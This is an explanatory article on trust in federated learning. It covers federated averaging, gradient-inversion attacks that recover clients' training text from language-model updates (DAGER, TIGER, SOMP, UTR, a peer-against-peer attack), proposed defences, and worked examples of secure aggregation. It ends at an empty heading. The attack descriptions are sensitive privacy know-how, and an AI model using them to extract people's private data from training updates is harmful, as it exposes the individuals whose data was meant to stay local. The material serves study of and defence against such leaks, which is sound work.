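# Servers and Anonymous Workers in Federated Learning: Why Neither Side Can Trust the Other

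## How a server and its workers train one model

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. A central server sends each device, or worker (many papers say "client"), a copy of the model. Each worker trains its copy on its own data and sends back the resulting numbers, and the server combines these into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to learn from the text people type and the photos they take on their phones without first copying all of it to a data centre.

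The server and its workers each depend on messages from a party they cannot inspect. The server gets a list of numbers from a phone but not the data behind them, so its operator cannot repeat the calculation to check it. The phone's owner cannot see what the server does with the numbers. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in a single sentence that their method still requires some trust in the server, and they put workers that send corrupted updates outside the scope of the paper. Researchers have been trying to replace that trust with something checkable ever since. Doing so for both sides at once is difficult, because the less a server can see of a worker's report, the less evidence its operator has for deciding whether to believe it.

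### One round of federated averaging

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A loss function measures how badly the model does on an example. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises. Moving every parameter a little against its slope lowers the loss. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeats this step many times.

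Suppose there are $K$ workers, and worker $k$ holds $n_k$ examples out of $n$ in all. The aim is to find the parameters $w$ that minimise

$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w),$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the average loss on worker $k$'s own examples. The fractions give every example the same influence, whichever phone it sits on. Nobody can calculate $f$ directly, since nobody holds all the data. Federated averaging (FedAvg for short) gets around this by alternating between training on the workers and averaging on the server. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, a review drawing mostly on Google's experience, still counted FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms in use. One round goes like this:

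1. The server picks a random fraction $C$ of the workers.
2. It sends each of them the current parameters, $w_t$.
3. Each worker divides its examples into batches of size $B$ and, for each batch $b$, takes the step $w \leftarrow w-\eta\nabla\ell(w;b)$. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. The worker goes through its data $E$ times, which makes $E\,n_k/B$ steps in all.
4. Worker $k$ sends its final parameters, $w_{t+1}^{k}$, to the server.
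5. The server takes a weighted average of the reports, and the result is the model for the next round:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}.$$

In this last formula $k$ runs over the workers in the round, and $n$ counts only their examples.

For example, three workers training a model with one parameter might hold 100, 300 and 600 examples and report the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The server weights each value by that worker's share of the data (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), so the new shared value is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.44. A plain average would be about 0.37 and would give each of the first worker's examples six times the influence of each of the third's. With a real model, the server repeats this sum for every parameter, and one of the small image classifiers in the 2016 paper had about 1.7 million.

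Workers take many steps before reporting so that training needs fewer rounds of communication. McMahan and colleagues spread a standard set of handwritten digits over 100 simulated workers, 600 images each, and counted the rounds until the model reached 99% accuracy. It took 626 rounds when each worker took a single step per round, but only 20 when each made five passes over its data in batches of ten, or 300 steps per round. When they redistributed the images so that most workers held only two of the ten digits, the benefit was smaller. The single-step method took 483 rounds and the 300-step method took 229. One of the other settings they tried needed 1,000, about twice as many as the single-step method.

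People type different things on their phones, so honest workers normally hold different data, which the literature calls heterogeneous or "non-IID". These differences affect trust as well as training speed. Two honest workers can report quite different numbers, so an unusual report is weak evidence of cheating.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks is not guaranteed to work. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers from different random starting points and averaged them, the averaged model performed badly. When they trained both from the same starting point, on different data, the average did better on the full training set than either original model. Every round therefore begins with the server broadcasting the current model to the workers, so the server always knows which parameters each worker was supposed to start from.

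### Parameters, changes and gradients

Papers differ on what exactly a worker sends, and the word "update" covers all of it. In the example above, suppose the shared value at the start of the round is 0.3. The first worker can report either its new parameter, 0.2, or the change, −0.1. The changes for the three workers are −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2. Their weighted average is +0.14, and adding that to 0.3 gives 0.44 again.

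Google's production system used a version of the second form. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how each phone multiplies its change by the amount of data it trained on, then sends both the product and that amount. In the example, the products are −10, +30 and +120. The server adds them to get 140, then divides by the total amount of data, 1,000. Changes compress better than full parameters. The server also needs only the two totals, so the system can use methods that hide the individual reports.

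The third form is the gradient itself. If a worker takes exactly one step, its report is $w^k=w_t-\eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient on its data, and anyone who knows $w_t$ and $\eta$ can turn this round:

$$g_k=\frac{w_t-w^k}{\eta}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the three gradients in the example are 1, −1 and −2. Their weighted average is −1.4, and one gradient descent step from 0.3 again gives 0.44. McMahan and colleagues used this equivalence to move from averaging gradients, which was already familiar, to averaging models.

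Kaheni, Lippi and colleagues point out in *FedSecure* that the same algebra lets a server that knows the starting model and the learning rate calculate a worker's gradient exactly. Without the rate, the server can still find the gradient's direction. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from gradients, so a worker that takes one step doesn't protect its data by sending parameters instead of the gradient. In practice, workers can hardly keep the rate from the server. In Google's system, the engineers who set up a training job chose the learning rate, and the instructions sent to each phone fixed the batches and the number of passes.

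After several local steps, the server can recover only the sum of the worker's gradients, not each one. The difference $w_t-w^k$ equals $\eta$ times that sum. The worker calculated each gradient at different weights, and the server did not see the intermediate weights. The sum still depends only on the starting model, the training instructions and the worker's data.

### Phones by the million, or a few hospitals

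Interest soon spread from phones to institutions that want a common model but cannot pool their records. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey from a workshop at Google, called the first setting "cross-device" and the second "cross-silo".

| | Phones and similar devices (cross-device) | Organisations (cross-silo) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | Up to 10 billion | Typically 2 to 100 |
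| Availability | A fraction at any one time | Almost always |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular worker | Each worker has a name or address |
| Participation | Probably once per training job | Possibly every round, with memory of earlier ones |
| Reliability | 5% or more fail or drop out in a round | Relatively high |

Avent and colleagues give typical sizes for the first column: 50 to 5,000 devices in a round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, one to ten days of training, and 100,000 to 10 million devices contributing to one model. For the second column, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, mention hospitals that train on medical records and banks that train fraud detectors on their combined financial data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) is an example of the banking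 use.

The trust problem is easier among organisations, though it remains. A hospital that joins a federated learning project has a name and usually a contract, and the server's operator can compare the hospital's updates from week to week. A phone that takes part in only one round has no earlier updates to compare. At least for phones, most defences against bad workers must therefore rely on what arrives within a single round.

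### What each side sees, and what it takes on trust

In plain federated averaging, the server sees every report the workers send, along with the amount of data each worker says it used. Its operator has to assume that the data exist and describe something real, that each worker started from the model it received and ran the training program as written, and that a thousand reports come from a thousand different devices. A worker can also shift the result by misstating how much data it used. If the first worker in the example claims 9,100 examples instead of 100, its report gets 91% of the weight, and the shared value falls from 0.44 to about 0.22, close to the worker's own value of 0.2.

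A worker has access only to its own data, the training program, and the shared model in the rounds it joins. Its owner has to assume that the server combines the reports and then discards them, that no one studies them one at a time, that every worker received the same starting model, and that the other workers are real. Other participants might also learn what a worker reported. If a round has only two workers, either one can subtract its own contribution from the average and work out the other's report, provided it knows the two example counts.

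"The server" may also refer to several parties. *SecureFL* (Kuznetsov, Chen and Zhao, 2021) distinguishes between the program that does the averaging, the cloud company whose machines it runs on, and the people who later use the finished model.

Security researchers call a party honest-but-curious if it follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from what it sees. Kuznetsov and colleagues apply the term to the cloud company, which has full access to the shared model but does not tamper with it. Daly and colleagues, in the 2024 review, use it for an attacker who cannot put new code on the server but may store and analyse everything that reaches it. This assumption is fairly generous when the suspected attacker is the operator, who writes the code. Another standard term, malicious, describes a party that may depart from the protocol in any way.

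A Byzantine worker is one that may send any message, whether because of a broken phone or an attacker. The term comes from a 1982 paper on unreliable computers by Leslie Lamport and colleagues. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) follows the usual set-up, in which at most $f$ of the $n$ workers are Byzantine and the server does not know which.

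Their paper also shows how the terms combine. Its server is honest-but-curious, and some of its workers are malicious. The malicious workers may give the server the secrets they share with honest workers. They also want to spoil the model, so they have no reason to tell the server that they are malicious. A claim that a method is "secure" holds only for the combination of parties its designers assumed.

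A zero-knowledge proof can let a server check a worker's report without seeing it. Such a proof convinces another party that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. For instance, a worker could show that no number in its update exceeds an agreed limit while keeping the update secret. Avent and colleagues list these proofs, along with remote attestation (a signed report from a device's hardware on what software it is running), as tools either side might use to show that it did its job.

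### Google's production round in 2019

The system that Bonawitz and colleagues described in 2019 is the classic practical example of this process. Google has since built a successor in which phones upload encrypted training data to protected hardware, but most research on trust between servers and workers assumes something like the older design.

An Android phone checked in with the server when it was idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as home wi-fi. Perhaps tens of thousands of phones checked in during a given window, and the server chose a few hundred and told the rest to try again later. It sent the chosen phones the current model and a plan, a file stating which stored examples to use and what to calculate. As their reports arrived, the server added them to a running total. If enough arrived before the deadline, it updated the model; otherwise it abandoned the round.

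Between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out, so the server normally invited 130% of the number it needed. As a result, it discarded a good deal of finished work. In one set of logs, 75% of phones trained and delivered their update, while another 22% trained but had their updates rejected because the reporting window had closed.

The system served about 10 million phones a day. One model it trained, with 1.4 million parameters, suggests the next word on Google's keyboard. Training took 3,000 rounds over five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. The model's first suggestion was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for a simpler statistical model.

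Later runs were bigger. Daly and colleagues (2026) report that training a Japanese keyboard model on the old system used 6,500 phones per round for 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. The server never assigned any work to 20.5 million of the others.

Google's server held individual updates in memory only and wrote nothing to disk until it had combined them, so there were no stored logs of single phones' updates to steal. Phones took part without a user identity. Engineers could deploy a training job only if it came from auditable code that colleagues had reviewed. Phone owners had to take most of this on Google's word. According to Daly and colleagues, they could opt out and, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their phones, but they could not verify what ran on the server. The 2024 review from Google concedes that it can also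 be difficult for the server's operator to check the work done on the phones.

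## What a worker's parameters reveal about its data

Keeping messages and photos on a phone protects them only if nobody can reconstruct them from the updates the phone sends. With a very simple model, this takes one division. It takes much more computation with a large language model, but by 2026 researchers could recover batches of training sentences almost word for word from a single update.

### One example, one division

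Neural networks consist largely of units that calculate $z=w\cdot x+b$. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by its weights $w$, adds up the results, and adds a constant $b$, called the bias. Let $\delta$ be the unit's error, meaning the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to $z$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\delta x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\delta.$$

If a worker trains on a single example $x$, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns $x$. For example, if $x=(3,-1)$ and the error is 0.5, the weight gradient is (1.5, −0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives (3, −1), which is the worker's data.

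A worker reveals just as much by sending parameters instead of gradients. Suppose the unit starts with weights (0.2, 0.4) and bias 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. After one step the worker reports weights (0.05, 0.45) and bias 0.05. The server subtracts the values it sent out and gets changes of (−0.15, 0.05) in the weights and −0.05 in the bias. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change again gives (3, −1). The server doesn't need to know the learning rate, because it cancels in the division.

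*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for units that switch off when $z$ is negative. A unit that is off has a zero gradient and reveals nothing about the data, but a layer usually has hundreds of other units.

If the worker also trains on a second example, (1, 3), again with an error of 0.5, the gradients add up to (2, 1) and 1. Their ratio is (2, 1), which is halfway between the two examples, so the division no longer recovers either one. Another unit in the same layer might have errors of 0.5 and 1.5, and its ratio would be (1.5, 2), a different mixture of the same two examples. The server now has many such mixtures and has to work out the examples from them.

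### Gradient matching, and why text is harder

The first general method for this was gradient matching. According to the history in Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Zhu and colleagues introduced it in 2019. The attacker has the model and the worker's gradient $g$, and looks for made-up data $x'$ that would have produced the same gradient:

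$$\min_{x'}\;D\big(\nabla L(x'),\,g\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two gradients. For a photo, the attacker starts with random pixels, calculates the gradient they would give, and adjusts the pixels to bring it closer to $g$. After enough adjustments the picture may resemble the original. Geiping and colleagues improved the matching in 2020.

An attacker can sometimes get the label of an example without any search. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) uses the fact that a classifier's error for each class is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct, so only the correct class has a negative error. If a model gives a photo of a cat a 70% chance of being a cat and 30% of being a dog, the errors are −0.3 for cat and +0.3 for dog.

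Gradient matching suits pictures because a slightly wrong pixel does little harm. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with no intermediate values between them. The attacker must also get the order right, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same tokens.

Researchers usually score recovered text with ROUGE, a measure that runs from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts the single words or tokens that the recovered and original texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words or tokens. Meerza and colleagues ran the 2019 method against BERT, a language model from 2018. For a single sentence, the method recovered many of the words but almost none of their order, scoring 58.6 on ROUGE-1 and 7.6 on ROUGE-2. With eight sentences in the batch, the scores fell to 16.1 and 0.7.

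### The span check

DAGER, a 2024 attack by Petrov and colleagues, avoids most of this searching by using the fact that text is made of tokens from a fixed list. Its successor, *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026), explains the central step.

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers. The number $d$ is the model's hidden dimension, or width: 768 for the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for GPT-J-6B. Stack the embeddings of all $T$ tokens in the batch as the rows of a matrix $Z$. The first attention layer multiplies $Z$ by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get $Q$, and the gradient for those weights is

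$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q}=Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}.$$

Each column of this gradient is a mixture of the embeddings of the tokens in the batch. If there are fewer tokens than dimensions, the mixtures fill only part of the space, called their span. The attacker can check whether each token in the vocabulary has an embedding in that span.

In a toy model with three dimensions, a worker's text might have two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). The gradient might have the columns (2, 1, 5) and (1, 3, 5). In both columns, the third number equals twice the first plus the second, as it does in both embeddings and every mixture of them. A token with embedding (1, 1, 0) doesn't fit this pattern, so the worker didn't use it.

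DAGER then finds the order of the tokens by running the same kind of test on partial sentences, using a later layer. In GPT-type models, each position depends only on the tokens before it, so the attacker can build a sentence from left to right. BERT-type models read the whole sentence at once, so the attacker can't build it this way. Kalikman and colleagues calculate that trying every arrangement of just two 16-token sequences would take about $1.3\times10^{35}$ attempts for a newer BERT-type model.

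The check stops working when the number of tokens reaches $d$. In the toy model, a third independent token would fill all three dimensions, and every word in the vocabulary would pass. GPT-2's limit of 768 corresponds to 48 sentences of 16 tokens. In the experiments of Meerza and colleagues, DAGER scored 75.3 on GPT-2 with 32 film-review sentences and zero with 64. Small disturbances also defeat the check, because an embedding that should lie in the span then lies slightly outside it. Kalikman and colleagues reduced DAGER's score to zero just by storing the gradients at lower numerical precision.

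### Larger batches, more steps and some noise

The newest attacks overcome three limits of earlier ones, each to a different extent. Earlier attacks needed small batches and few local steps, and they failed once a worker added noise. For years, defenders could therefore reasonably say that these attacks worked only in the laboratory.

Attacks have made the most progress on batch size. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) first narrows the vocabulary with a looser version of the span check, then generates many plausible sentences. It calculates the gradient each would produce and looks for a small set whose weighted gradients add up to the observed one. At each step, it picks the sentence whose gradient best fits the part still unexplained, recalculates the weights of all the sentences chosen so far, and subtracts their contributions.

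Li and Li tested SOMP on GPT-J-6B with film reviews cut to at most 512 tokens. With four reviews in the batch, SOMP scored 89.3 and DAGER 58.4; with eight, they scored 73.5 and 39.2; with 16, they scored 76.4 and 31.6. Li and Li label the scores for four and eight reviews ROUGE-L, a measure of longer matching sequences, in one table and ROUGE-2 in another. They report that SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 on both GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba.

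Harder text is more difficult to reconstruct. Meerza and colleagues attacked BERT as it trained on clinical notes from a hospital database. Their ROUGE-1 score was 86.6 for a batch of one note, 50.9 for eight and 11.2 for 128. Google's keyboard model trained on an average of 400 sentences per user, while most of these experiments stop at 128. Still, the limit for span-based methods depends on the number of tokens relative to the model's width, so a batch that is safe with a small model may not be safe with a large one.

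Extra local steps give less protection than one might expect, even though they leave the server with only the sum of a worker's gradients. Li and Li tested this on GPT-2 with film-review sentences. When the worker made ten passes through its data in batches of four, SOMP scored about 95 on ROUGE-1, and after 20 passes it still scored 95.7. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raised the ten-pass score to 99.8. This makes sense because if each step barely moves the weights, all the gradients are nearly those of the starting model, and their sum is close to a multiple of the first.

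Noise is a more serious obstacle, and Kalikman and colleagues designed TIGER to cope with it. DAGER accepts or rejects each token, whereas TIGER starts with a random embedding and gradually moves it towards the span, using the gradients of 15 layers at once. It chooses the nearest real token only at the end. A little noise shifts the target but doesn't remove it.

The table gives TIGER's ROUGE-1 scores on Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, with sequences of 16 tokens. The noise level is the standard deviation of the random noise added to each entry of the gradient.

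| Sequences in the batch | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored 85.8 to 93.7 without noise and zero at every other noise level in the table. A worker that adds a little noise and sees the older attack fail could therefore greatly overestimate its privacy.

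TIGER has limits that help defenders, however. In a separate test, Kalikman and colleagues found that noise barely harmed the trained model's accuracy until it exceeded 0.01. They ran the attack with noise only up to 0.001, and at that level TIGER already recovered little from a batch of eight sequences. TIGER was also far more sensitive to noise when it attacked EmbeddingGemma, a BERT-type model. Without noise, it scored 60.3 on a batch of 16, but the smallest amount of noise cut its score on a single sequence from 90.8 to 48.1. The attacker also has to know how many sequences the batch contains and how long each one is.

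Neither SOMP nor TIGER has been tested against full differential privacy, which limits the size of each contribution before adding noise and tracks the total leakage.

### Training only a small part of the model

Training and sending a large model takes a lot of computation and bandwidth, so workers often freeze the original weights and train only small added modules, called adapters. They then send far fewer numbers, which might seem to reveal less about their data.

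Chen and colleagues show that this can be wrong. An adapter compresses each embedding into fewer dimensions and then expands it again. Its first layer has weights and biases, so the server can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient for each unit, as in the example at the start. Each ratio is a mixture of token embeddings. Their attack, UTR, uses the span of these mixtures to find which tokens the worker used. It then assembles the tokens into candidate sentences, discards those that are ungrammatical or make little sense, and checks the rest against the gradient of a second adapter deeper in the model.

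On Qwen2.5-7B, UTR scored 100 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for batches of 128 sentences on all three datasets. On GPT2-Large, it did as well on one dataset but failed completely on the other two once the batch reached 64. Mathematically, the attack can't identify more distinct tokens than the adapter's narrowest layer has units, which explains this kind of failure.

Meerza and colleagues got much weaker results with two other ways of training a small part of a model, SLoRA and FedAdapter. With four sentences in the batch, their attack on Llama-2 7B scored 96.6 on ROUGE-1 when the worker trained the whole model, 55.7 with SLoRA and 41.1 with FedAdapter. The design of the added modules probably accounts for much of the gap. Chen and colleagues placed an adapter directly after the embeddings and made its narrow layer half as wide as the model, and their tests show that narrower adapters leak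 less. They say UTR doesn't apply directly to other kinds of lightweight training.

One defence, setting the smallest 90% of gradient entries to zero, still let UTR recover 60% to 65% of the text, and even at 99% it recovered about a quarter. A second defence, adding strong noise, reduced recovery to under 2% but ruined the model. The server added this noise to the combined update after seeing each worker's own gradient, so the noise does not protect a worker from the server.

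### One participant against the others

The attacks described so far assume that the server, or an eavesdropper, has one worker's update. Shrikanth and colleagues showed that an ordinary worker can sometimes recover other workers' sentences from the average update alone.

The participant receives the model before and after a round. The difference, divided by the learning rate, is the average gradient $G$ of all $c$ workers. It knows its own gradient $g$, so it can calculate the average of the others:

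$$R=\frac{cG-g}{c-1}.$$

If three workers have gradients of 1, −1 and −2, the plain average is −2/3. From this average and its own gradient, the first worker calculates $(3\times(-2/3)-1)/2=-1.5$, which is the average of the other two workers' gradients.

The attack then has to separate the sentences that remain in $R$. In many models the embedding table has one row per token, and only the rows for tokens that someone used have nonzero gradients, so the attacker can list those tokens. The attack uses the model to string them into candidate sentences, guided by the gradients of the output layer. It accepts a candidate only if the candidate's gradient appears in $R$ at a consistent strength for at least three of its tokens, including one near the end. It then subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences from $R$ and searches again for sentences they had masked.

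In one test, four workers each trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and repeated subtraction raised the total to 100, or 78.1%, with no false sentences. In tests on averages containing up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly, and every sentence it accepted was real. DAGER and SOMP recovered none exactly. The attack also retrieved a street address and telephone numbers from company emails.

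Secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, would not stop this attack, because the attacker uses only that sum.

The attack requires workers to train the whole model and the server to take a plain or weighted average of their raw gradients. But Shrikanth and colleagues report that recovery was the same across 20 combinations of local step counts and learning rates. The full method also requires a "parallel-residual" architecture, in which the two main parts of each layer work side by side instead of one after the other. Pythia and GPT-J have this design, but GPT-2 and Mistral-7B don't. A reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences from GPT-2, 38 of them exact, and recovered seven from Mistral-7B.

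Even on Pythia, precision fell from 100% to 80% for texts of 64 tokens and to 66.7% for texts of 96. Recovery also falls as the average covers more text, to about 40% with 512 short sentences and eventually to almost nothing. Every level of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced recovery to zero, but limiting the size of the gradients had no effect. The attack also failed when the server used FedAdam, an update rule that rescales each entry of the average, though they warn that an attack designed for that rule might succeed.

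The danger seems greatest when only a few organisations train a model together. A hospital that joins every round receives the model before and after each round and may know how many others took part. A phone that joins once normally receives only the starting model, and hundreds of others may take part in the same round.

### Finding a record, or only confirming it

All of these attacks try to reconstruct data the attacker doesn't have. Membership inference has a narrower aim, which is to find out whether a worker trained on a particular record the attacker already has. The answer can be damaging by itself. If the worker is a cancer clinic and it trained on someone's record, the attacker learns that the person was probably a patient there.

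For text, reconstruction and membership inference are closely connected. UTR's last step is a membership test that checks whether the worker's gradient contains a finished sentence. An attacker who already has a short list of possible sentences can skip the difficult step of generating them and go straight to the test. Low reconstruction scores are therefore limited evidence of privacy, because an attacker that couldn't produce the text might still have recognised it if someone had supplied it.

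### Changing the data, or not sending weights

A worker can make its gradients reveal less by changing its data before calculating them. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces GHOST, which replaces each token with one that has a different meaning but a similar embedding, chosen to keep the model's internal values close to those for the original sentence. Feng and colleagues argue that noise alone often fails because a slightly wrong gradient still leads to a word of similar meaning. With GHOST, the strongest attacks they tried recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, and the trained models were comparable to ones trained on the real text.

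FedSecure, the proposal of Kaheni and colleagues, is more radical: workers never send their weights at all. Each worker $i$ keeps its own copy $w_i$ and trains under the condition that all copies must end up equal. For three workers and one parameter, two equations are enough: $w_1=w_2$ and $w_2=w_3$. FedSecure writes each as a pair of inequalities, such as $w_1-w_2\le0$ and $w_2-w_1\le0$, and gives every worker its own part of the four left-hand sides:

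$$g_1=(w_1,-w_1,0,0),\quad g_2=(-w_2,w_2,w_2,-w_2),\quad g_3=(0,0,-w_3,w_3).$$

In each round, a worker sends the server two lists. One tracks how far the workers' copies of the model are from agreeing, and the other contains penalties for disagreement. The server averages both lists and sends the averages back. Each worker then takes a gradient step on its own loss, adjusted by the penalties, which gradually pull the copies together.

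This hides the weights only if the server doesn't know the functions $g_i$. If the first worker starts at 0.2, its first list is (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0), and anyone who knows $g_1$ can recover the weight. Kaheni and colleagues therefore assume the constraints are private and suggest that a trusted third party could assign them. Their experiments used the constraints printed in the paper.

The third party would have to choose private constraints that also mix different parameters together. The paper's proof creates new constraints by taking weighted combinations of the old ones, which only multiplies all of a worker's parameters by the same secret number. The penalties start at zero, so each worker's first step is an ordinary gradient step, and in the worker's next message the server receives that gradient multiplied by the secret number and the learning rate. In the example at the start, the server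 would have (1.5, −0.5) and 0.5, both multiplied by the same unknown factor, and dividing the first by the second would still give (3, −1).

Message size is another difficulty. As the algorithm is defined, each worker sends $4(n-1)$ numbers for every model parameter, where $n$ is the number of workers. That is 36 times the size of an ordinary update with ten workers and almost 2,000 times with 500 phones. The constraints also tie particular workers to each other, so it is unclear what happens when a phone drops out. The experiments did not test this, because every worker took part in every round.

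With ten workers, FedSecure reached 88% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 93% for plain federated averaging. A method that adds noise reached 72% or 34%, depending on how much it added. On a harder set of small colour photos, FedSecure reached 59%, compared with 73% for plain averaging and 41% or 17% with noise. Kaheni and colleagues didn't run an attack on any of these methods, so the figures show how much accuracy FedSecure loses but not how much privacy it provides. Workers would also have to trust the third party that hands out the constraints, because if it shared them with the server, the server's operator could read the weights again.

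## Hiding each worker's update from the server

Most of the attacks in the previous section start with one worker's update. But in federated averaging, the server only needs the total of the updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server calculate this total without learning any single update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version for phones, which can't contact each other directly and often drop out.

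### Masks that cancel

Suppose three workers hold the values 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a pairwise mask. The masks are 20 for workers 1 and 2, 4 for workers 1 and 3, and −6 for workers 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered worker adds the mask to its value and the other worker subtracts it.

| Worker | Value | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 20 + 4 | 29 |
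| 2 | 7 | 7 − 20 + (−6) | −19 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 − 4 − (−6) | 11 |

The three messages add up to 21, the same as 5 + 7 + 9, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a limit $R$, like hours on a clock. With $R=100$, worker 2 would send 81 instead of −19, and the total of 121 would wrap around to 21. Without wrapping, a very large message would suggest a large value. If each mask is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $R-1$, then so is each wrapped message, whatever the worker's value.

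A real update is a long list of decimals. The worker scales and rounds them to whole numbers and masks each one separately. For the weighted average, the worker sends its change multiplied by its number of examples, as in Google's production system. It also masks the number of examples and sends it as one more entry in the list.

### Agreeing on masks through the server

A mask has to be as long as the update, so exchanging whole masks with hundreds of other workers would mean sending far too much data. Instead, each pair of workers agrees on a short secret called a seed. Both feed it into the same pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. Because they use the same seed and generator, they get the same mask.

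The workers can only talk through the server, so they need a way to agree on a seed without the server learning it. They use Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard method from the 1970s. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Worker 1 picks a private key, 3, and publishes the remainder when $5^3$ is divided by 23, which is 10. Worker 2 picks 7 and publishes the remainder of $5^7$, which is 17. Worker 1 calculates the remainder of $17^3$, worker 2 calculates the remainder of $10^7$, and both get 14, their shared secret. Besides 5 and 23, the server has seen only 10 and 17. With numbers this small it could try every private key, but with the sizes used in practice nobody knows a feasible way to find the shared secret.

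### Why each worker needs a second mask

Pairwise masks cancel only if every worker reports. If worker 3's battery dies after the workers have agreed on their masks, the server receives only 29 and −19. These add up to 10, but the other two workers' unmasked values add up to 12. The server's total still includes the masks 4 and −6, which worker 3's report would have cancelled.

Workers prepare for this with secret sharing. Each worker splits its private key into shares and sends one, encrypted, to every other worker. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, but fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it. With a threshold of two, for example, a worker can hide the secret 12 in the line $12+5x$ and hand out its heights at $x=1$, 2 and 3, which are 17, 22 and 27. Any two of these points determine the line, and so its height at $x=0$, which is the secret. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line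 can pass through it and any possible secret. Larger thresholds use curves with more bends.

When worker 3 drops out, the other two send the server their shares of its key. The server rebuilds the key, recalculates the two leftover masks, and subtracts their sum, −2, from 10 to get 12. Bonawitz and colleagues rejected the simpler method of asking the survivors for the seeds they had in common with worker 3, because more workers might drop out before replying, and each of them would need another recovery.

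But worker 3 might only have been slow. If its message, 11, arrives after the server has rebuilt the key, the server can undo both masks and get 11 + 4 − 6 = 9, the worker's actual value. A malicious server could also learn this value by falsely claiming that worker 3 had dropped out.

Each worker therefore adds a second mask of its own, made from a random seed $b_u$ that it also splits into shares. Worker $u$ sends

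$$y_u=x_u+G(b_u)+\sum_{v>u}G(s_{u,v})-\sum_{v<u}G(s_{u,v})\pmod R,$$

where $x_u$ is its update, $G$ is the generator and $s_{u,v}$ is the seed it has in common with worker $v$. If the workers' own masks are 8, 3 and 13, they send 37, −16 and 24. When all three report, the total is 45. The workers give the server shares of the seeds for their own masks, and the server subtracts 24 to get 21. If worker 3 drops out, the server starts from 37 − 16 = 21, subtracts the other two workers' own masks (11) and the leftover pairwise masks (−2), and gets 12. When worker 3's message finally arrives, removing its pairwise masks turns 24 into 22, which its own mask still hides.

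A worker's own mask would not be enough to hide its update without the pairwise masks, because the server has to remove the own mask of every worker that reports. The protection depends on the other workers never releasing shares of both a given worker's private key and its own-mask seed, though they may release shares of either one.

A malicious server could try to get around the rule by telling some workers that worker 3 had dropped out and others that it had reported. In the version of the protocol that guards against this, workers sign the list of those that reported and release shares only after they see $t$ signatures on the same list. The server would therefore need $2t$ signatures to get shares released for two conflicting lists. If $c$ of the $n$ workers collude with the server, they can sign both lists, but honest workers sign only one, so the server can collect at most $n+c$ signatures.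 The attack therefore fails if $2t>n+c$.

### What the protocol guarantees

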